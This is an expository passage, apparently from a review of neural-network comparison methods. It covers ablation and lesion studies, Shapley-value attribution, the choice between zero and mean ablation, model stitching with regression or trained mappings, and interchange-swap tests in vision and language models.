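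The pattern was simpler in the AlexNet trained without labels. The more strongly a class activated a group of selective units, the more accuracy on that class fell when Prince and colleagues silenced them. The average correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.57, and it was still −0.54 when they silenced only the 1% most face-selective units in each layer. Activation therefore predicted the effect of silencing fairly well, though it left about two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

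We could instead select units by directly estimating their effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues did this for ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026). The simplest estimate multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that activation changes. They mainly used a more stable version that averages over several steps, then looked for groups of channels that tend to contribute together. When they used this method to choose 2% of a layer's channels for the class "black widow", silencing those channels greatly reduced accuracy for that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, selecting channels by contribution worked more reliably than selecting them by activation.

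Contributions could help explain a low correlation in the two-network test. The mapping may have selected the wrong units in A, or A may use the right units differently from B. We could use contributions to search A for any group of units whose silencing reproduces B's deficit profile. If such a group exists and the mapping missed it, the mapping selected the wrong units. If an extensive search finds no such group, the two networks probably distribute the computation among their units differently.

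The size of the lesion also affects the comparison between ridge and lasso. If ridge's 4,096 weights follow a bell curve around zero, the largest 41 make up only about 3.6% of the total absolute weight, whereas lasso's largest 41 might make up all of it. The ridge lesion in the case study may therefore have left most of the signal behind the prediction intact, which could by itself produce a profile unlike lasso's. If lasso left fewer than 41 non-zero weights, some of the units silenced in its lesion had a weight of zero and were chosen arbitrarily, but Prince and colleagues do not report how many weights were non-zero.

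We could silence more units for ridge, but larger lesions are less specific. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), silencing the 0.5% of a language model's units most involved in syntax had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar test, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of the units silenced, the effects were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the ratio between them fell from more than five to about 1.2. Testing lesions of several sizes, each against random groups of the same size, would show whether ridge and lasso still disagree when their lesions remove a similar share of the prediction.

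### Units that cover for each other

Silencing a unit may have no effect because another unit does the same job. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes such a pair in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. When both units were silenced, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had recognised with either unit silenced alone.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) discusses the "Hydra effect" in language models, where silencing an attention layer causes later layers to change their behaviour and partly repair the damage. The measured loss then understates the silenced layer's importance.

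Redundancy is a particular problem for lasso. Suppose B has one wheel unit and A has two identical ones. Lasso may give all the weight to one of A's units. Silencing that unit will do little harm because the other still works, while silencing B's only wheel unit will do a lot, so the profiles will differ even though both networks use wheels in the same way. Ridge gives the identical units equal weights, so a lesion based on ridge is more likely to include both, provided that splitting the weight doesn't push them out of the top 1%.

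Multi-site lesions address redundancy by silencing units in many combinations. A common way to summarise the results is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Start with all the units silenced and switch them on one by one in a random order. Each unit earns the improvement in performance that occurs when it comes on, and its Shapley value is the average of what it earns over all the possible orders:

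$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, $S$ is the set of units already on when unit $i$ comes on, and $v(S)$ is the network's performance with only the units in $S$ working.

For example, suppose a network recognises buses only if a window unit and at least one of two wheel units are working. Its performance is 1 if it recognises them and 0 otherwise.

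| Unit | Loss when silenced alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Window unit | 1 | 2/3 |
| First wheel unit | 0 | 1/6 |
| Second wheel unit | 0 | 1/6 |

The window unit gets the point in four of the six orders, when it comes second or third. Each wheel unit gets it in one order, when the window unit comes first and that wheel unit comes second. Silencing one unit at a time would suggest that wheels don't matter at all, whereas the Shapley values add up to the intact network's performance and assign a third of it to the wheel units combined.

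Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multi-site lesions in a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Silencing one neuron with all its 11 connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. According to the Shapley values, this neuron was the most influential in the network.

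The neuron controlled the action "do nothing". An input kept driving it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Without the self-connection, the neuron became overactive and the player mostly froze. Cutting the input as well restored performance. Neurologists have seen similar cases in animals and people, in which a second brain lesion partly reverses the effects of the first.

Multi-site lesions require a lot of computation. Even this tiny network has too many combinations of neurons and connections to try them all, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders in which to lesion them. Doing the same for a layer of 4,096 units would take about four million lesions, each followed by a test on thousands of images. Dividing the layer into 40 groups of similar units would reduce this to 40,000. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the method to networks with several performance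 measures or outputs, so in principle each group could have a Shapley value for every class. These values would form a deficit profile that takes redundancy into account.

Silencing a direction instead of individual units takes less compute. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that silencing single units with readable functions made almost no difference to a language model's predictions. It attributes this to "redundancy, not irrelevance", because training had spread each feature over many units, and recommends removing the feature's direction from all of them at once.

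A mapping already provides such a direction. Let $x$ be the list of A's activations for one input, with each unit's mean subtracted, and let $w$ be the list of weights that predict one target unit. Replace $x$ with

$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Then $w\cdot x'=0$ for every input, so the mapping can predict only the target's mean. This lesion removes the whole prediction whether the weights are sparse or dense, so it would compare ridge and lasso more fairly than silencing 41 units for each. For a group of target units, we would remove all of their directions together.

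Even then, other directions in A may contain the same signal. Refitting the regression after the lesion would reveal this. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) uses a similar check when predicting brain activity from a language model, replacing some of the activations with their means and then refitting the ridge regression.

### Zero or the mean?

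Setting a unit to zero removes its signal, but it can also give the next layer a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. Some of the damage may come from this strange input rather than the missing signal.

The main alternative is to replace the activation with its mean over many inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. One can also use the unit's activation on a different input, which is always a value the unit really takes.

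Whether it is better to silence a unit by setting it to zero or to its mean depends on how the unit normally behaves. Suppose a unit's activation stays close to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting it to zero moves it ten standard deviations from its usual value, while setting it to its mean changes it by only about 0.5 for a typical input. Suppose instead that a ReLU unit outputs 0 for 90 images out of 100 and 10 for the rest, so its mean is 1. Setting it to zero changes nothing for the 90 images, but setting it to its mean gives each of them a false activation of 1. These small errors can add up if we silence hundreds of such units.

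This may explain why studies disagree. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing activations was significantly less damaging than replacing them with their means in convolutional networks trained on small photographs. The opposite seems to be true in transformers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeroing too aggressive, since maintaining good performance then required keeping more of the model's components. Because the components share a residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant one can disrupt relevant ones later in the network.

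The two-network test should at least use the same silencing method in A and B. If their profiles match when units are set to zero but not when they are set to their mean, the match probably reflects unusual activations more than the units' normal jobs. A third option is to add random noise to the weights. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) prefers this for comparing damaged models with patients, partly because zeroing random units has abrupt effects that don't increase steadily with the amount of damage.

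### Lesions in language models

Language models have no fixed list of object classes, so their deficit profiles consist of losses on different tasks. Researchers usually select the units to silence with a localizer, a method from brain imaging that compares responses to two kinds of input. To find language units, for instance, they might compare responses to sentences and to strings of nonsense words.

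AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used this method on 18 models in *The LLM Language Network*. Silencing the language-selective units made the models drastically worse at language tasks, but silencing random units did not. They found units specialised for reasoning and for social understanding in only some of the models.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offers a more mundane explanation for the language result. Some units in language models have unusually large activations whatever the input, and a method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to select them. Zeroing these units could harm a model even if they have nothing to do with language. A random group matched only in size would contain few of them, so the random groups in the two-network test should also match the chosen units in activity.

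Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested the method more severely. They used 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, they compared responses to ten stories about false beliefs with responses to ten about outdated photographs. For mathematics, they compared responses to hard and easy sums. They then silenced either the top 1% of units, the 1% with the lowest activation, or a random 1%.

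Silencing the top units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, silencing the lowest units reduced accuracy significantly more than silencing either the top or the random ones. The mathematics units also mattered more for the theory-of-mind tests than the theory-of-mind units did.

With only 20 stories, many of the units may have been selected by chance. A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units has 131,072 units, and even if none responded differently to the two kinds of story, about 1,300 would pass a statistical test at the 1% level, as many as were in the whole top group. The result for the lowest units may have a simpler cause. Transformer layers can output negative values, so if "lowest" meant most negative, these units had values far from zero and zeroing them was a large change.

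The choice of control matters for other studies too. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) silenced theory-of-mind units in 20 language models and compared the effects with silencing the "least active" units. It found no credible loss in general language ability, and concluded that theory of mind and understanding implied meaning rely partly on the same units. But if the least active units can be as important as Jamaa and colleagues found, they are a poor baseline, and random units with similar activity would be safer.

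Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used lesions and regression in the reverse order, first damaging a model and then measuring how well ridge regression could predict brain activity from it. The brain data came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in their native English, Chinese or French. In six multilingual models, the researchers estimated which individual weights (not whole units) were important for all three languages and which for only one, then set the top 1% of each group to zero.

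Removing the shared parameters lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. It also severely damaged the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, and giving every token in Qwen2.5's vocabulary equal probability would produce a perplexity of about 150,000. The damaged model was therefore much worse than random guessing, so its activations could be expected to predict the brain less well. Cui and colleagues included a control with randomly chosen parameters, but acknowledge that general damage may still explain part of the drop.

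The language-specific lesions are more informative because they left the models largely working. In the model shown in detail, removing the parameters for one language reduced the prediction most for native speakers of that language. The English and French lesions also affected speakers of the other language more than they affected Chinese speakers. This is a deficit profile with three entries, which general damage alone would not easily produce.

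Cui and colleagues suggest varying the size of the lesions and comparing them with other lesions that reduce general performance equally. The same control would work for two artificial networks. The random groups of units silenced in A would be chosen to lower average accuracy as much as the units picked by the mapping do. If silencing the mapped units still gave a profile more like B's than silencing the random groups did, the difference would have to come from their effect on particular classes.

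## Can one network use the activations predicted from another?

A regression with an R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the target's variance unexplained, and the score does not show whether the target network's performance depends on that tenth. Stitching tests this by running the target network on the predictions. The researcher feeds an image to network A, applies the mapping to the activations of one of its layers, replaces the activations of a layer in network B with the predictions, and runs the rest of B. The usual score is relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by B's.

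### Fitted mappings and trained mappings

Lenc and Vedaldi stitched networks together in their early work on retrained networks. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of obtaining the mapping. Direct matching is the regression described so far, which uses only the activations of the two layers. Task loss matching runs images through the whole stitched network and adjusts only the mapping until the output is right. Direct matching tests whether A's layer predicts B's activations closely enough for B to work, while task loss matching tests whether any linear mapping of A's activations can make B produce the right answers.

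The networks in each stitched pair shared an architecture but had different initial weights. In ResNet-20, which classifies small photographs, trained mappings were nearly perfect at most layers, and even the worst reached a relative accuracy of 80%. Least-squares mappings did fairly well at many layers but failed badly at several others. In the later layers, a mapping that could only rotate the activations did as well as an unrestricted one.

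Training from random weights sometimes got stuck at a poor mapping, but starting from the least-squares solution worked consistently. A stitch can therefore fail just because its training failed.

They also stitched larger Inception V1 networks that judge 40 yes-or-no attributes of celebrity faces. The table gives relative accuracies at three depths. In the last two columns, A had learned to classify ImageNet photographs instead of faces.

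| Layer | Faces to faces, least squares | Faces to faces, trained | ImageNet to faces, least squares | ImageNet to faces, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3b (early) | 98.73% | 99.86% | 95.90% | 99.62% |
| 4d (middle) | 98.80% | 99.91% | 93.45% | 98.42% |
| 5b (late) | 99.92% | 100.08% | 95.57% | 97.02% |

Always giving the more common answer for each attribute already scores 87.63%, so these figures are less impressive than they look. The least-squares mapping from ImageNet at layer 4d recovers only about 47% of B's improvement over that baseline, and the trained mapping recovers about 87%.

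### When a small error ruins the output

Suppose B's layer has two units, $t_1$ with a variance of 99 and $t_2$ with a variance of 1. B sorts images into two equally common classes by the sign of $t_2$ and ignores $t_1$. One mapping predicts $t_1$ perfectly but outputs the mean of $t_2$ for every image, while another predicts $t_2$ perfectly but always outputs the mean of $t_1$.

| Mapping predicts | Pooled R² | Mean R² | Stitched accuracy |
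|---|---|---|---|
| Only $t_1$ | 0.99 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only $t_2$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 100% |

Neither way of averaging R² identifies the mapping that B can use. If the next layer gives unit $j$ the weight $v_j$, the prediction errors change its sum by

$$\Delta=\sum_j v_j\,(\hat y_j-y_j)$$

Least squares minimises the total squared error without using the weights $v$, but the harm that errors do depends on those weights. Large errors do no harm if the weights on them are zero or if the errors cancel, and small errors do a lot if they line up with large weights.

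The difference matters most when the mapping can't carry every signal. If the mapping above could carry only one, least squares would keep $t_1$ and training on the task would keep $t_2$. Csiszárik and colleagues saw this pattern in mappings limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, where those trained on the task did better than least-squares ones of the same size. When they started from the least-squares mapping and trained it on the task, R² fell as the stitched network improved.

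Weighting each regression error by the gradient of B's output, to emphasize errors that affect that output, brought no consistent gain. Giving more weight to large activations helped substantially, at least in the small ten-layer network tested.

### What sparsity costs

In the same ten-layer network, Csiszárik and colleagues added a lasso penalty to both kinds of mapping and varied its strength. The accuracy of regression-fitted mappings dropped drastically once 80–90% of the weights were zero, while that of trained mappings declined much less steeply. They concluded that the relationship between two layers is usually more complicated than a pairing of units.

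This network's widest layers have 64 channels, so at 80–90% sparsity each target unit in those layers is still predicted from 6 to 13 source units on average. Li and colleagues' conv1 mapping was sparser, with about 95% of its weights at zero, but they evaluated it only by prediction error.

Part of the drop in performance may come from the penalty rather than from the missing units. Lasso also shrinks the weights it keeps, which makes the predicted activations too small for B's later layers. Refitting those weights without a penalty would separate the two effects.

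### Trained mappings can work too well

If stitched accuracy measures similarity, a layer should be most similar to itself. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) checked this in ten copies each of a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer. They also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding the corresponding layer in another copy. The table shows how often each method picked the right layer. Guessing would be right 1/8 and 1/12 of the time, since 8 and 12 layers were compared.

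| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other copy, ResNet | Other copy, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Trained mapping, stitched accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Regression, stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Regression, prediction error | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

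Regression passes the same-network test almost by definition, since any layer predicts itself without error. The trained mappings failed this test even though their training started from the regression solution. Between copies, regression identified layers better when scored by its prediction error than by the stitched network's accuracy. No method did well on the transformers.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training finds unnatural activations that happen to produce the right answers. For each layer, they trained a detector to tell that layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector could separate the trained mappings' output from B's normal activations almost completely, even when the stitched network was very accurate. When a regression-fitted mapping gave high accuracy, its output looked normal.

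This also helps explain the puzzling earlier finding in *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) that even distant layers can be stitched with high accuracy.

### Stitching networks that carry different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) made a more basic objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They trained B to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape was useful, and trained A on plain patches of colour. They then trained a mapping on images where each digit always had its own colour. The stitched network was more accurate than B alone, although A had learned nothing about shape.

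Some information about shape might still have leaked through A. To rule this out, they removed the digits and trained the mapping to turn each colour into a digit, red into 0 and so on. B scored 99.0% on ordinary digits, and the stitched network scored 100% on colour patches at every layer they tried.

They also replaced A with random vectors clustered by class. When they fed this noise into an ImageNet classifier after its second block of layers, the classifier scored 96.59%. It scored 100% when the noise entered later and below 5% when it entered earlier. The same classifier scores 76.13% on photographs. They also fed activations for ten classes of ImageNet photographs into a network trained to recognise ten birds by their songs. With the mapping placed just before the final layer, the network sorted the photographs with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 77.98% on its own birdsong task.

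Smith and colleagues attribute these results largely to clustering. Suppose A's activations form ten tight clusters with centres $m_1,\dots,m_{10}$, and B answers "class $c$" when it receives the activations $t_c$. The mapping needs only to satisfy

$$W m_c+b=t_c\qquad\text{for } c=1,\dots,10$$

A mapping from a wide layer can generally satisfy these ten equations for any assignment of clusters to classes, whatever the clusters represent, just as a regression with many weights can fit any target on a few inputs. Smith and colleagues confirmed that a network stitched to itself can learn to classify every 7 as an 8, especially in the later layers.

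Fitting the mapping by regression removes some of this freedom, because the mapping has to reproduce B's own activations, but it doesn't remove the problem. If 95% of the variance in B's layer lies between classes, a source that encodes only the class reaches an R² of 0.95. Testing on held-out images doesn't help if colour and shape are correlated in them too. Subtracting each class's mean before computing R² would help, as would testing on images where the cues vary independently.

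Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, confirmed that regression can give misleading results in this way. Their source network was trained on photographs in which one coloured pixel revealed the class, and it did little better than chance on ordinary photographs. In deep layers, it still appeared highly similar to a normally trained target network, whether they fitted the mapping by regression or trained it to reproduce the target's outputs.

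They propose a repair:

1. For each photograph, start with random noise and adjust it until A's layer responds almost as it did to the photograph.
2. Fit the mapping on these altered images, using B's own responses to them.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If B relies on the same cues as A, B should also respond similarly to the altered image and the photograph, so the mapping will transfer. Otherwise, B's responses to the altered images will be of little use for predicting its responses to photographs. With this procedure, agreement between the pixel network and the normal one quickly fell to chance.

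The test is strict enough that scores also dropped, though less sharply, for two ordinary networks that differed only in their random seed. The altered images can look like noise to a person, so part of that drop may come from inputs that neither network would receive in use. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for deciding which version is right.

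### Swapping a single variable

Ordinary stitching replaces a whole layer, so it can't show which part of the layer matters. In *Model Alignment Search*, Satchel Grant replaces only a shared part and leaves the rest of the target's activations in place. Each network gets its own matrix $Q$, which can rotate, reflect and uniformly scale its activations, so the mapping is about as strict as Procrustes. After the rotation, the first few coordinates should hold the shared content. If $D$ selects those coordinates, the new activations for B are

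$$h_B'=Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_Bh_B+D\,Q_Ah_A\big]$$

For example, suppose B spreads a count $n$ and another signal $m$ over two units, as $(n+m)/\sqrt2$ and $(n-m)/\sqrt2$. If B has counted five items and $m$ is 1, the units are at 4.24 and 2.83, and rotating them gives $(n, m) = (5, 1)$. If A has counted three items, swapping in its count gives (3, 1), and rotating back gives 2.83 and 1.41. Both units have changed, even though only the count was swapped. B should now behave as if it had counted three items.

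The main experiments used small networks that receive a sequence of items and must then produce the same number of response symbols. Training adjusts both matrices so that swaps work from A to B, from B to A and within each network, and the reported score is the accuracy in the worst direction. Swaps of all the content relevant to behaviour worked well between recurrent networks trained from different seeds. They worked poorly between a recurrent network and a transformer, although the two had fairly high CKA similarity. The transformer recalculates the count from the whole sequence at every step, so changing one stored activation doesn't change its output in the same way.

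Swapping only the count worked less well between networks trained on different number tasks, such as rounding the count to a multiple of three. Swapping it within each of these networks worked, which suggests that the networks encode number differently.

Ordinary stitching was more lenient, working almost perfectly with a mapping of only two dimensions, while the swaps needed about four. This is because a stitched mapping only has to find one set of activations that triggers each correct response, whereas a swap has to work alongside whatever else B's layer contains at the time. Even so, swapping can't guarantee that the shared part is free of irrelevant activity, and most of the tests used very simple tasks.

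### How flexible can the mapping be?

Ivanova and colleagues warned that a powerful enough mapping can hide the difference a researcher wants to measure. In the extreme case, if A's layer responds differently to every input, a lookup table can turn its activations into B's, regardless of what either network has learned.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a related result for swaps between a network and a hypothetical algorithm. Under fairly mild assumptions, including that the network solves the task, an unrestricted invertible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They then trained flexible mappings on Pythia language models, using the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. With these mappings, even models with random weights, which could not do the task, passed the swap test almost perfectly.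 A linear mapping scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model.

The flexible mappings failed on sentences with new names, so they had partly memorised the old names. A researcher who needs a nonlinear mapping should therefore hold out whole kinds of input, not just individual examples, and run the same test on untrained networks.

These results favour simple mappings, but a linear mapping can miss content that a network uses. For example, small recurrent networks can store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. However, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly.

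Linear mappings can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with an idle unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Suppose its activation $g$ is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and another unit, $m$, makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both sentences are singular, so $m$ is −1. A rotation can combine the two units into

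$$u=\frac{g+m}{\sqrt2}\qquad\qquad v=\frac{g-m}{\sqrt2}$$

If we take $u$ from the sentence about a woman and put it into the one about a man, $m$ rises from −1 to 2, and the model now writes "The man next to the counter are". The rotation makes gender appear to control the verb. Using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found such false features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

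Silencing the idle unit would expose the mistake in this example, because the model's verbs would stay the same.

### Lesions and transplants

A lesion tests whether a network needs certain units, while a transplant tests whether the predicted activations are enough for another network to work. Neither result implies the other. For example, a wheel unit that A's later layers don't use can still supply B with a good wheel signal, so the transplant succeeds even though silencing the unit in A has no effect.

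| Lesion in A | Transplant into B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same deficits as in B | Succeeds | Both networks use the content, and the mapping carries it |
| No deficit | Succeeds | A carries the content but ignores it, or other units cover for the silenced ones |
| Same deficits as in B | Fails | Both may use the content, but the mapping loses something B needs |

The two tests work best on the same units. If we replace only B's wheel units, the rest of the layer may be enough to recognise most buses, and a high accuracy would say little about the transplant. A lesion provides the missing baseline:

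$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{transplant}-\text{lesion}}{\text{intact}-\text{lesion}}$$

Suppose B recognises 80% of buses when intact, 50% when its wheel units are fixed at their means, and 74% when those units are set to the values predicted from A. The predictions recover 24 of the 30 percentage points lost, or 80% of the loss. Repeating the test with ridge and lasso mappings would show how much of the content B needs is preserved by each.
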